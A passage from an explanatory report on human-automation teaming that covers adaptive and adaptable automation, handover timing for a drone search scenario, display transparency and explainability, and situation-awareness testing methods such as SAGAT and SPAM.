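Once a search is under way, the coordinator or the software might change the division of work if another seems better. In adaptable automation, the person makes this decision. In adaptive automation, the system makes it and can act when the person is too busy to ask for help. The system's trigger might be a set time, a critical event, a drop in the person's performance or a physiological signal. For example, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*) used brain signals to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control.

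In a 2021 review cited by the National Academies committee, Gloria Calhoun reported that adaptable automation had generally done better in direct comparisons on workload, performance and user preference, but noted that there were few studies. Other work cited by the committee found that adaptable automation can add manual work and that operators sometimes become too busy to change the level of automation themselves. Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024) make the same point about already overtaxed pilots in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*.

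These findings can both be true. When there is time to choose, the effort of choosing may be small compared with the disruption of an unexpected change. At the busiest moments, when help matters most, choosing may take too much effort.

Newer studies have not settled the question. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement between the two, in which the AI proposes to take over and the pilot accepts or refuses. Participants flew simulated combat missions without assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, and with this AI.

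| Measure | No assistance | Pilot switches on the autopilot | AI proposes, pilot decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

The results favour the AI's proposals, but they come from a pilot study, and the proposals may not account for all of the improvement. The AI could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, so participants were using more capable automation as well as a different way of starting it. The researchers list the sessions in a fixed order, with the AI's proposals last in each round. If participants flew them in that order, practice could explain part of the improvement.

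*Teaming With Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies and found that changing the automation during a task reduced workload and moderately improved performance compared with fixed automation or manual work. The analysis doesn't show who should make the change, because it grouped switches made by the user with those made by the system. It also describes Kaber and Endsley's intermediate levels of automation as improving performance, which contradicts Kaber and Endsley's own summary, so readers should treat its averages with some caution.

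Johnson reports that, in experiments by Sauer and colleagues, people under high stress who could change the automation themselves used more active strategies and felt more confident than people whose system changed it for them. When the system took over because a person's performance had dropped, that person sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. People may experience such a takeover as a reprimand. In low-stress conditions, no arrangement had a clear advantage on the main task.

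### When the system reads the operator

An adaptive system needs a reliable signal for when to change the division of work, and signs of a person's mental state are difficult to use for this. In the air traffic experiment, Griffiths and colleagues asked students about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement every three minutes. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed for each one-point rise above their own average workload on a ten-point scale, and 1.40 times less likely for each such rise in fatigue. But an earlier study by the same group found no effect of workload, and the new experiment did not replicate its findings on fatigue and trust.

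A designer needs evidence about what each change in automation does, as well as a reliable sensor, because even an accurate reading doesn't determine the right response. If a student is overloaded, more automation could reduce the load, but it could also slow the student's response to the next failure. Less automation might keep the student better prepared while adding to the load.

In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, Vogl (2026) proposes separate checks for the quality of the data, the interpretation, the forecast and the action, with stronger evidence required before the system takes more authority. The checks are separate because the same physiological change might reflect workload, stress, fatigue or a faulty sensor, and correctly predicting trouble doesn't establish that the system's intervention would help.

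In his hypothetical example, a pilot is flying an approach when the system forecasts a risk of drifting off course. The system postpones a minor reminder until the busy moment has passed, but it doesn't take over the flight controls, because a forecast of risk alone doesn't justify that. Nobody has yet shown that these checks improve results, but limiting uncertain systems to small, reversible changes seems sensible.

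Direct evidence on working systems is scarce. Vogl and colleagues' 2024 review of adaptive automation in aviation began with 2,555 search results, about half of them duplicates, and ended with 13 articles that had applied it. Many of the others only discussed the idea. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with software agents and found that researchers often gave little attention to how teams adapt.

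In 2005, Miller and colleagues recommended mixing adaptive and adaptable automation, taking account of workload, competence and predictability. For the search, a mixed policy might work as follows.

- **The coordinator has time to choose.** The coordinator changes the division, and the software confirms what it now controls.
- **The coordinator is busy but can respond.** The software proposes one change, which the coordinator can accept or refuse with a single press. Everyone knows beforehand what the software will do if there is no answer.
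- **The coordinator cannot respond, or there is no time.** The software takes a protective action that the team agreed on earlier, then reports it. The coordinator can cancel the action when able to do so.

The last case includes a coordinator who has fainted or whose radio has failed. Such a coordinator can't respond to a request to choose, just as an unconscious fighter pilot can't switch on ground-collision avoidance. The protective action should still be narrow. A coordinator's silence might justify moving a drone away from the helicopter, but not changing the search priorities.

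### A time budget for a handover

A designer can check whether a handover is feasible by comparing the warning time with the time the person needs to take over. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second toward the helicopter's airspace when its software loses the helicopter's position and can no longer plan a route. The drone alerts the coordinator when it is 100 metres from the boundary, which gives the coordinator 10 seconds' warning.

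The coordinator needs 2 seconds to notice the alert, 7 to understand the situation, and 4 to decide and act. After those 13 seconds, the drone will be 30 metres inside the helicopter's airspace by the time the coordinator's order takes effect. These figures and the savings below are invented, and a real team would have to measure them.

| Design | Notice | Understand | Decide and act | Total needed | Warning | Time to spare |
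|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 s | 7 s | 4 s | 13 s | 10 s | −3 s |
| More noticeable alarm | 1 s | 7 s | 4 s | 12 s | 10 s | −2 s |
| Alert shows the drone, the boundary and the reason | 2 s | 4 s | 4 s | 10 s | 10 s | 0 s |
| One button sends the drone back the way it came | 2 s | 7 s | 1 s | 10 s | 10 s | 0 s |
| Better alert and button together | 2 s | 4 s | 1 s | 7 s | 10 s | 3 s |
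| Warning comes 5 seconds earlier | 2 s | 7 s | 4 s | 13 s | 15 s | 2 s |
| Drone slows to 5 m/s at the warning | 2 s | 7 s | 4 s | 13 s | 20 s | 7 s |

A better alarm cannot solve this problem alone, because the handover would still take 11 seconds even if the coordinator noticed the alarm instantly. Understanding the situation takes the most time, and it would take less if the coordinator already knew which drone was near the helicopter. The button is in effect a very short play, and it works because the team has settled the decision beforehand, as pilots and designers have for a go-around.

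The two designs that leave no spare time are not safe enough, because response times vary. If 7 seconds is an average, some coordinators will sometimes need 10. The driving research on secondary tasks suggests that a coordinator who is talking to the ground team may take much longer. The designer should allow for slow responses under realistic conditions and keep some time in reserve.

The earlier choice of what to automate matters too. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the time difference between the two kinds of automation was longer than the entire warning in this example. The comparison is imperfect because those students had to discover each failure without an alert, but it suggests that a designer who has automated too much of the task may not be able to recover the lost time by improving the button.

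An earlier warning would give the coordinator more time but would probably bring more false alarms, because the software has to predict further ahead. Slowing the drone also gives more time without that drawback, though it delays the search. The software could also stop the drone outside the boundary if the coordinator hasn't responded. If stopping takes 2 seconds, the drone has to start braking no later than 8 seconds after the warning. The coordinator can then take as long as necessary, if the drone has enough battery and is hovering somewhere safe.

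Not every machine can stop safely. An aeroplane has to keep moving, and a car that halts in a fast lane creates a new danger. A fallback must not depend on the part that has failed. In this example, the software has lost the helicopter's position, so it cannot steer around the helicopter. It can still stop at a boundary it stored before it lost the signal.

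## Showing the operator what the automation is doing and why

In the time budget for the handover, we assumed that an alert showing the drone, the boundary and the reason would help the coordinator understand the situation three seconds sooner. Real displays don't always help that much, and in a few experiments extra information made people slower or less observant. The effect depends on which facts the display adds, where it puts them, and whether the operator needs them now or could learn them later.

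### Display transparency and explainability

Automation researchers use "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". Builders of remotely operated robots usually want seeing-through, where the controls respond so quickly and the images are so vivid that the operator forgets the machine is there. Seeing-into means that a person can tell what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Supervisors need seeing-into, because if they forget the automation is there, they will not notice when they need to intervene.

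The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency from explainability by timing. Display transparency shows the operator in real time what the automation is doing, while explainability shows afterward what led to an action or recommendation.

Suppose the second drone leaves a possible sighting of the walker at 17:50. A transparent display shows that the drone is leaving to recharge and that its replacement will arrive at 18:20. An explanation might add that the software normally keeps a fifth of the battery in reserve but raised this to a third because of the headwind. At 17:50 the coordinator needs the times, because the ground team is on its way and expects a drone overhead. The headwind rule will be more useful on the next search, when it will help the coordinator predict how long each drone can stay.

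This is why Endsley assigns display transparency to situation awareness (SA) and explainability to mental models. SA concerns the present and the near future, so a fact supports it only if it arrives while it is still true and there is still time to act. A mental model lasts from one search to the next, so the coordinator can improve it at any time before needing it again. Explanations also take time to absorb, which a busy operator doesn't have. The committee concludes that in fast-moving work, explanations mostly improve SA later, by improving the operator's mental model. If there is time to think, as when a planner compares routes for the next day, an explanation can affect the decision directly.

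Both kinds of information matter more when the system learns. If the software changes its battery rule after each search, the coordinator's mental model goes out of date, and one-time training cannot keep it current. The display then has to supply what the coordinator no longer knows.

Transparency and explainability overlap more than the definitions suggest. "Leaving because of the headwind" is a reason, but the coordinator could use it immediately. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) instead defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it, regardless of timing. This distinction is useful because a coordinator can see a battery reading without knowing what it implies. The committee's version is more practical for laying out a screen, since it ties each item to the moment when somebody needs it.

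Explanations can also mislead. The committee cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust without giving them meaningful new information, and others in which people came to rely too much on the automation. Explanations can be too long as well. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, explained a conclusion by printing the chain of rules behind it. Such complete accounts, which one group of researchers calls "soliloquies", gave users some insight but were a poor match for what people want from an explanation.

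### Chen's three levels

The most widely used scheme for deciding what to display is Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, a three-level model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe how one group of researchers applied it to a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The last column below applies the model to the search.

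| Level | What the display shows | Squad robot | Search drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goals and current actions | Its present resources | Hovering over the sighting by the stream, with 40 per cent battery |
| 2 | Its reasoning | What it gives priority to as it follows the squad | Keeping a larger reserve because of the headwind |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | The effect of its choices on its later resources | Leaves at 17:50; replacement due at 18:20, give or take five minutes |

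Chen's levels match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but they describe the display rather than the person. A coordinator can read "leaves at 17:50" on the screen and only perceive it. To project, the coordinator must connect that time with the ground team's arrival at 18:10.

A single percentage on the screen may not make clear where the uncertainty lies. The committee uses a scheme by Endsley and Debra Jones that separates four kinds of uncertainty. In the search, the camera image may be poor (uncertain data), the warm shape may be a deer (uncertain comprehension), the walker may have moved on by the time the team arrives (uncertain projection), and sending the team may not be the best choice even if everything else is right (an uncertain decision). The coordinator would respond differently to each. Another pass by the drone could settle whether the shape is a deer, but it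 would not show where a moving walker will be in 40 minutes.

The three levels describe one machine, so they leave out part of what an adaptive team needs. The committee adds the team's current goals, how functions are distributed, and each member's tasks and ability to do them. A display could meet all three of Chen's levels for the second drone without showing whether the software or the coordinator was flying it.

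### Endsley's design process, applied to a Tesla

Endsley's method, SA-Oriented Design, starts from the goals and decisions that a goal-directed task analysis has identified. The designer uses a set of design principles to lay out the display around those decisions, then tests it with people doing the job. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* extends the method to AI and uses automated driving in a Tesla as its example.

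Slides from an earlier talk by Endsley list the principles for automation. The table pairs these principles with problems she recorded in her own Tesla, where the steering assistance and the cruise control could switch on and off separately. The remedies in the last column are illustrations, not her findings about the car.

| Principle | What the driver has to be able to tell | What it might mean in the car |
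|---|---|---|
| Salience | Which functions are on, and how close they are to their limits | Separate, conspicuous signs for steering and speed |
| Support for mode changes | Whether the automation has engaged, and when it unexpectedly gives back control | A sound and a message when the steering switches off but the cruise control stays on |
| Understandability | What it is doing | A mark on the car ahead that it is following |
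| Transparency | Why it is doing it | "Slowing for the car joining from the right" |
| Predictability | What it will do next | A warning that the car will speed up once the lane is clear |

On these slides, "why" belongs on the live display with "what" and "what next", so Endsley's division allows reasons on the screen. A reason short enough to read while driving can support the driver's current awareness, but an explanation of how the software learned to recognise merging traffic would have to wait until the car is parked.

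The process differs from exposing whatever the software computes. A car's software might hold hundreds of distance estimates, but most of them are irrelevant to the driver's decision about whether to take the wheel.

### What the experiments found

The clearest gains come from experiments in which people judge a machine's proposals. Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants defend a military base with unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. A program proposed plans, and participants decided whether to use them. One display showed only the basic plan, another added the program's reasoning, and a third showed both, plus the program's projections and uncertainty.

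According to figures quoted by the National Academies committee, adding the reasoning raised correct use of the program's advice by 11 per cent and correct rejection by 12 per cent. Adding uncertainty then raised correct rejection by another 14 per cent but correct use by only 2 per cent. Showing the program's uncertainty therefore mainly helped people catch its mistakes. Participants did not report a higher workload, but they could take time to consider each proposal, whereas an operator has limited time to respond when a drone is heading for a boundary.

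Wickens and colleagues (2022) reviewed 15 studies and found good support for using transparency to reduce out-of-the-loop problems. Kunze and colleagues (2019) found that people took over from automation better when it displayed its uncertainty, but this also increased their workload.

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues is more cautious. They searched for experiments in safety-critical work that compared more and less transparent automation, and kept 17 of 1,575 papers. The results depended on the task people were doing.

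| The person's job | Experiments | SA | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the machine's proposals | 6 | Measured in only one, with conflicting results | No change | Usually better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, but higher in one | Mostly better, but worse in one experiment |
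| Only watch | 6 | Mostly unchanged, with some gains | Mixed | Too few measurements to tell |

Nine of the studies measured situation awareness, and none found that transparency reduced it. But 12 of the 17 used students or other non-experts, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Every experiment also compared less information with more by adding each level to the previous ones, so none can show whether a forecast would help as much without the reasoning behind it.

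Three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, included in the review, used licensed nuclear operators. In two of them, the automation controlled individual components, and the display showed its activity next to the relevant equipment, with further detail on other screens. The operators reported a lower workload, responded faster and detected more problems. In the other experiment, an automated agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and two extra screens showed its current step, alerts and past actions. The operators' awareness did not improve, and they detected fewer deviations in the plant than operators without the screens.

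Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the extra screens drew their attention. The comparison changed both the automation and the screens, so it doesn't prove that separate displays are bad. It is still a reason to show the automation's activity beside the thing it controls. In the search, a drone's departure time belongs beside its symbol on the map.

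The content matters at least as much as the position. In one of the nuclear experiments, operators rated their own SA higher when a spoken message included why the equipment had failed as well as what had failed, though these ratings may partly measure confidence. In another study, a robot announced that it saw an obstacle and was turning away. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision made no difference to people's SA, probably because they could already work that out. In a study where people supervised a robot on a track, the more transparent version increased their workload, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

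Differences like these may be why a meta-analysis by Rajabiyazdi found no dependable average gain in task performance. The average combines displays that gave operators information they wanted with displays that gave them information they weren't looking for. It is a poor guide to any particular design, but it is also no basis for assuming that a more transparent display will improve performance.

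Newer research focuses more on when the information helps. Verhagen found in simulated tasks that the effects of transparency and explanations depend on how much the person and the machine rely on each other. In morally sensitive situations, people took on more responsibility when the machine explained the possible consequences of a decision. Tests of speed and accuracy would miss this change in how people see their own role. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) considers fighter pilots whose autopilot handles the manoeuvring so they can do other combat tasks. It aims to help them divide their attention well between the autopilot and those tasks. A display that kept their eyes on the autopilot all the time would not achieve this, even if they understood the autopilot perfectly.

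### Before, during or after the mission

Endsley and Christopher Miller, who helped develop the playbook approach, disagree about when people should receive this information. Endsley argues for the live display, particularly with systems that learn. Operators' mental models of such systems will often be incomplete or out of date, so they cannot reliably predict from their training what the system will do.

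Miller objects that people in demanding military work will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI system while using it. He would provide the information beforehand in training, planning and briefings, and afterwards in debriefings and reviews. The National Academies committee reports both positions and leaves the question to further research.

Each of them is right about different facts. A coordinator can learn in a briefing what a drone does when its radio link fails, so if that happens during the search, the screen needs to show only "link lost". But the coordinator can't learn in a briefing who will be flying the third drone at 17:40. The display has to show facts that change during the task, however busy the operator is.

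Miller's argument against showing reasons is strongest for the busiest moments, and Endsley would agree with much of it, since she also expects people to absorb long explanations at other times. Their disagreement matters most when a system changes its behaviour between the briefing and the event, because the briefing is then wrong and the operator may be too busy to read a correction. One option is to stop the software from learning during a mission, so that it behaves as it did when people practised with it, but then it cannot improve until the mission is over.

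### An experiment with Army aviators

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested the display and the method of handover together in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL). The participants were 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: turning off warning lights, retuning a radio when they heard their call sign, keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumping fuel to hold two tanks near a set level.

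Automation could take over any of the four tasks. The researchers set it to perform at about 80 per cent (85 for the joystick task), roughly as well as a novice or slightly better, so that automating everything would not always be the best choice. The software used a model with a workload score for each of 192 combinations of tasks to decide when to reallocate them. It picked the task whose automation would help most if the estimated workload rose above an upper threshold, and picked a task to give back to the operator if the estimate fell below a lower one.

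In the voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to follow the suggestion. In the forced sessions, the software made the change itself and the aviator could not override it.

The researchers also showed or hid a side panel that contained the workload estimate and the thresholds, and let the aviator adjust to some extent how the software made its decisions. They called the sessions with the panel "transparent" and those without it "opaque". Without the panel, the aviator could not see why the software would act. But the switches for the four tasks stayed on the screen throughout and showed who controlled each one, so the "opaque" sessions did not test opaque delegation.

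Each aviator did a 10-minute session under each of the four combinations, in a balanced order. From time to time the simulator froze and its screen went blank while the aviator answered questions about the situation. In the averages below, higher is better except for workload.

| Measure | Panel hidden, forced | Panel hidden, voluntary | Panel shown, forced | Panel shown, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
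| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload as aviators rated it (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

The report's summary recommends opaque displays by default. It says they reduced workload and improved comprehension and projection. The averages, as the report labels them, support only the claim about comprehension, and they show much better projection with the panel.

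The claim about workload has a similar problem. The researchers reversed the sign of some scores so that a higher number always meant more workload. Their table gives multitasking efficiency as −0.62 and −0.64 without the panel and −0.76 and −0.83 with it. Undoing the reversal, as in the table above, shows that the aviators multitasked better with the panel. The only other workload measure that differed reliably between the two displays was the score for the warning lights, which was also better with the panel. The aviators' own ratings barely changed.

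The table's column labels may be swapped. If so, the projection and multitasking results would support the summary but the comprehension results would contradict it, so the summary is not fully correct under either labelling. A separate analysis in the report, which combined the awareness measures into the single score that best separated the two displays, also agrees with the labels as printed. Sessions without the panel scored high, and better projection lowered the score. The report's conclusion is also inconsistent, since it credits transparency with supporting projection in one sentence and opacity in the next.

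USAARL's *Technical Reports* web page, last modified on 10 November 2026, has no correction among its featured reports. It does include a later, milder summary of the whole project by Vogl. The summary says that extra transparency was "not consistently beneficial" and could take up attention, and it no longer recommends opaque displays by default.

Until the laboratory explains the discrepancy, the experiment is not good evidence for hiding the panel. It isn't clean evidence for showing the panel either, because the panel gave aviators some control over the software as well as information, and either could have made the difference. The one projection question the report quotes was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which an aviator could answer correctly without predicting anything the automation would do.

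The result on handovers is more reliable because it doesn't depend on which display was which. Voluntary handover raised comprehension from 0.70 to 0.85 without the panel and from 0.57 to 0.82 with it. One sample comprehension question asked which tasks the automation had handled during the previous round. This is close to what a person in an adaptive team most needs to know, and an aviator who has just pressed a switch has good reason to remember it. The finding supports the expectation that people keep better track of changes they choose (adaptable automation) than of changes the system makes (adaptive automation).

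Perception scores were lower with voluntary handover, at 0.51 and 0.60 against 0.62 and 0.66, perhaps because deciding about handovers took attention away from the lights and gauges. But the aviators did much better on the radio task, so as a group they did not simply fall behind.

Vogl and colleagues also found that aviators spent less time looking at the automated fuel task if they had chosen to automate it. They interpret this as greater trust, which it may be, although trust questionnaires showed no reliable difference. But the automation was deliberately imperfect, and looking less at imperfect automation is also how operators fall out of the loop. The sessions were too short to show whether the aviators would have become complacent, and the experiment did not test how well they recovered from a sudden failure.

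### What to show always, on request and afterwards

A designer can sort most items by how quickly they change and how soon the operator might have to act on them. The division below follows from the evidence above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| When | What to show | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Who controls each function | "Drone 3: coordinator" beside its symbol on the map |
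| Always | The target and limits now in force | River first, two passes, clear of the helicopter |
| Always | The next change, and when it will come | "Leaves 17:50, replacement 18:20" |
| Always, when it applies | A warning that the automation is unsure or near a limit | "Camera unreliable under trees" |
| With each proposal or automatic change | A short reason | "Helicopter position lost" |
| On request | The readings, thresholds and rejected alternatives behind a decision | Battery forecast for each possible route |
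| Afterwards | A record of handovers, with the full reasons and any errors | Why the software twice mistook a deer for the walker |

Information that is always on display helps only if people notice it. The McCain's consoles always showed which station had the steering, but neither sailor took in the label. A change also needs its own signal, such as a sound or a message that stays until somebody acknowledges it, because people can easily miss an item that disappears. The only warning for the pilots who lost their altitude limits was that two indications were missing.

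The warning about limits is the hardest of these to provide. The National Academies committee points out that an AI system may be unable to detect when it is operating beyond its limits, and a display cannot show what the software has not detected. In the search, the designers can permanently mark the woods on the map because they know the cameras miss people under trees, but they cannot provide such a warning for a weakness they have not discovered.

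The automation needs to give a reason, which can be just a few words, for both its proposals and its automatic changes. People use the reasons to catch bad proposals, as Mercado's participants did. With an automatic change, the operator had no part in the decision and may suspect a fault if no reason is given. For emergency takeovers, Vogl and colleagues recommend a clear justification and a quick way for the pilot to take control again.

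Showing the remaining detail only on request keeps the screen clear, but it relies on people asking for it. In an experiment on managing uninhabited vehicles, participants who could choose how much detail to see picked the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions, and did so more often when a mission seemed difficult. They used the automation's advice no more accurately than with a fixed display. An overloaded coordinator may not ask, so the display should always show what they need to take over a drone safely.

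Long explanations belong in the record made after the search. The coordinator can then go through each handover with the engineers, compare what the drones did with what the coordinator expected, and find the rules that nobody had explained, such as the larger battery reserve in a headwind. Those rules then go into the next briefing. If the engineers have since changed the software, the briefing should begin with what it now does differently, because an experienced coordinator will otherwise keep expecting the old behaviour.

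## Testing whether the team shares an accurate picture

A coordinator who hears about a new battery rule in a briefing may forget it by the next search, and a departure time on the map doesn't help someone who hasn't looked at it. To find out what people know, a tester can stop the work, question them, and compare their answers with the actual situation.

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The tester freezes a simulation without warning, blanks every screen and asks each person about the situation at that moment. The simulation then continues. The US Army aviators who tried voluntary and forced handovers answered questions of this kind.

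### When to stop and what to ask

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, recommends giving people three to five practice runs before testing. Each test scenario should have at least two or three freezes, with at least three minutes before the first and three to six minutes between freezes. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions.

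The freezes should come at random times, because someone who can predict a freeze will study the screen just before it. In an adaptive team, though, purely random freezes may miss the half-minute after a handover, when the coordinator is most likely to be wrong about who has control. A tester could place some freezes at random moments within that half-minute and scatter the rest, so that a handover doesn't signal that questions are coming.

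The questions come from the goal-directed task analysis. Someone who has lost track of the situation can still answer a poor question correctly, as with the aviators' question about the next workload rating.

| Level | Poor question | Better question | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is drone 3 all right? | Who is directing drone 3? | The name matches the simulator's record |
| Comprehension | How important is it to search thoroughly? | In which of the sectors already searched could the drones most easily have missed the walker? | The sector matches the one with the lowest true chance of detection |
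| Projection | Will a drone have to leave soon? | Which drone will leave next, and when? | The drone is right and the time is within two minutes |

The tester has to set the tolerances before the test, based on how large an error would change a decision. A two-minute error in a departure time is probably harmless, but a twenty-minute error could leave the ground team with no drone overhead.

Each answer is then either right or wrong. The review advises against adding the scores for different levels together, and the aviator experiment shows why. Voluntary handover lowered perception scores but raised comprehension scores. With the side panel hidden, the average of the two rises only from 0.66 to 0.68, so a tester who saw only the average would conclude that the method of handover made no difference.

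### Interruption and memory

Critics of SAGAT object that stopping the task may change how people do it. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, replied that none of the 11 studies that tested this found that stopping the task harmed performance or increased workload. This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because a small study can easily miss a modest effect.

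It also leaves out a subtler version of the objection. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that the questions can remind people of things they had stopped thinking about. A coordinator who has just been asked who is directing drone 3 will probably check when the screen comes back. Researchers still don't know how much freezes alter awareness in this way.

The other main objection is that SAGAT tests memory. With the screen blank, a coordinator who can't recall a drone's departure time gets the question wrong, even if finding it on the map would take only a second. Endsley looked for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory and found no support for one, which weakens the objection. It still has some force for facts that people sensibly leave on the screen, but much less for who has control, because an operator who feels sure of the answer has no reason to look it up.

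A rival technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), avoids both the freeze and the blank screen. The tester asks one question at a time while the work goes on, and records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. But answering is an extra task, and six of the 15 studies that checked found that SPAM harmed performance or added to workload. People can also put off a question until they are less busy, so the answers may come mostly from easier moments.

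Endsley also compared how often each technique detected a difference in awareness that researchers expected to find. SAGAT did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64 per cent of its studies. These figures are probably too high for both techniques. According to *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), a study could count as a success if just one of its several comparisons came out as expected.

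SAGAT is still the best-supported technique for a simulator, but it can't be used on a real search because nobody can stop the search. In *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*, Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen describe an alternative for fighter pilots. After the flight, an instructor replays the mission from cockpit video and sensor tracks, pauses at each important decision, and asks what the pilot understood at the time. The instructor marks each answer against the reconstruction. This doesn't interrupt the mission, but the pilots have to remember what they believed before they knew the outcome.

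### Why self-ratings differ

The most common questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks people after the task to rate how aware they felt, using a few general scales that suit almost any job. This is much easier than asking direct questions, but most studies that used both methods found no significant correlation between them.

People's ratings of their own awareness can differ from their actual awareness because they can't rate what they don't know they have missed. A coordinator who wrongly believes that the software is flying drone 3 doesn't know there is a mistake to report. Ratings also depend on the result. If the team finds the walker, the coordinator is likely to remember the search as well under control, even if the success was partly luck. Endsley concluded that self-ratings mostly reflect confidence and workload.

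Low awareness can make a job feel easier. Harris and colleagues report that fighter pilots who had lost track of a simulated battle tended to have a low workload and perform poorly, because they didn't realise they should be working harder. A designer who relied on pilots' own reports might take the low workload as a good sign.

Confidence is still worth measuring if testers keep it separate from accuracy. They can ask people how sure they are of each answer. A coordinator who is wrong but unsure will probably check the map, while one who is wrong and certain will act on the mistake. If confident errors cluster on one item, the designer should add an alert for it, because people who feel certain won't check it themselves.

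### Scoring the person and the machine together

To test shared situation awareness, the tester asks two team members the same question and compares their answers. Saner et al. do this pair by pair, using only the items that both members need. Endsley and Jones list four possibilities: both members are right, only one is right, both are wrong in the same way, or both are wrong in different ways. If the tester also records which member was right, the second possibility splits in two, giving five outcomes.

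The machine's answer comes from its logs. For most items, the tester reads the value the software was using at the moment of the freeze. For a projection, the tester can copy the software's state and run it forward to see where it would have sent each drone.

Suppose a tester freezes a simulated search five times and each time asks about the eight items that the coordinator and the drone system share. That gives 40 probes, with the following invented results.

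| Shared item | Both right | Only the coordinator right | Only the software right | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search priorities | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker's last known position | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How thoroughly each sector has been searched | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unresolved sightings and who is checking them | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
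| Who is directing each drone | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Airspace the helicopter will need | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| When each drone must recharge | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Where each drone will go next | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **26** | **4** | **7** | **2** | **1** |

Four percentages follow from the totals:

- **The coordinator's accuracy:** (26 + 4) ÷ 40 = 75%
- **The software's accuracy:** (26 + 7) ÷ 40 = 82.5%
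- **Agreement:** (26 + 2) ÷ 40 = 70%
- **Correct agreement:** 26 ÷ 40 = 65%

The agreement score also counts the two probes on which the members were wrong together. They add only five percentage points here, but a team could also reach 70 per cent agreement by being right together on 10 probes and wrong together on 18. Harris and colleagues therefore score accuracy and similarity separately.

The agreement figure also doesn't show what to fix. On 11 of the 12 probes where the two disagreed, one of them had the right answer. If they had shared everything they knew and always settled on the correct answer, both would have been right on 37 of the 40 probes. More communication could not have helped with the other three, because neither had the right answer.

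All seven of the errors that only the coordinator made concern the drones' control, batteries and routes, which suggests a problem with the display. Three of the four that only the software made concern priorities and sightings. If the logs show that the coordinator heard this news by radio but never entered it, the team needs a quicker way to enter it. Five probes per item are too few to be sure of either pattern, but they are enough for the designer to decide where to look first.

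All three probes that both members got wrong concern how thoroughly the drones had searched. On two of them, both members counted a wood as well searched after a single pass, although the cameras would have missed most people under the trees. Shared errors like this are the hardest to notice because the members agree. Checking the map doesn't help a coordinator who has doubts, since its coverage figures come from the software and contain the same error. Team members with separate sources of information have a better chance of catching each other's mistakes.

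For the same reason, the correct answers must come from the simulator, not the machine's logs. If the tester marked the coordinator against the logs, the two shared errors would count as correct, and the four probes where the coordinator was right and the machine was wrong would count as mistakes. The coordinator would score 28 out of 40, which is the agreement figure.

If a question has only two possible answers, such as "Has sector 4 been searched?", two members who are both wrong must give the same answer, so the test cannot show whether they made the same mistake or different ones. "How likely is it that the drones would have spotted someone in sector 4?" can show this, because two wrong members can give different estimates.

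These scores measure only shared situation awareness (SA). To measure team SA, the tester also has to ask each member about things only that member needs to know, such as when the ground team will reach a sighting.

### How well awareness predicts performance

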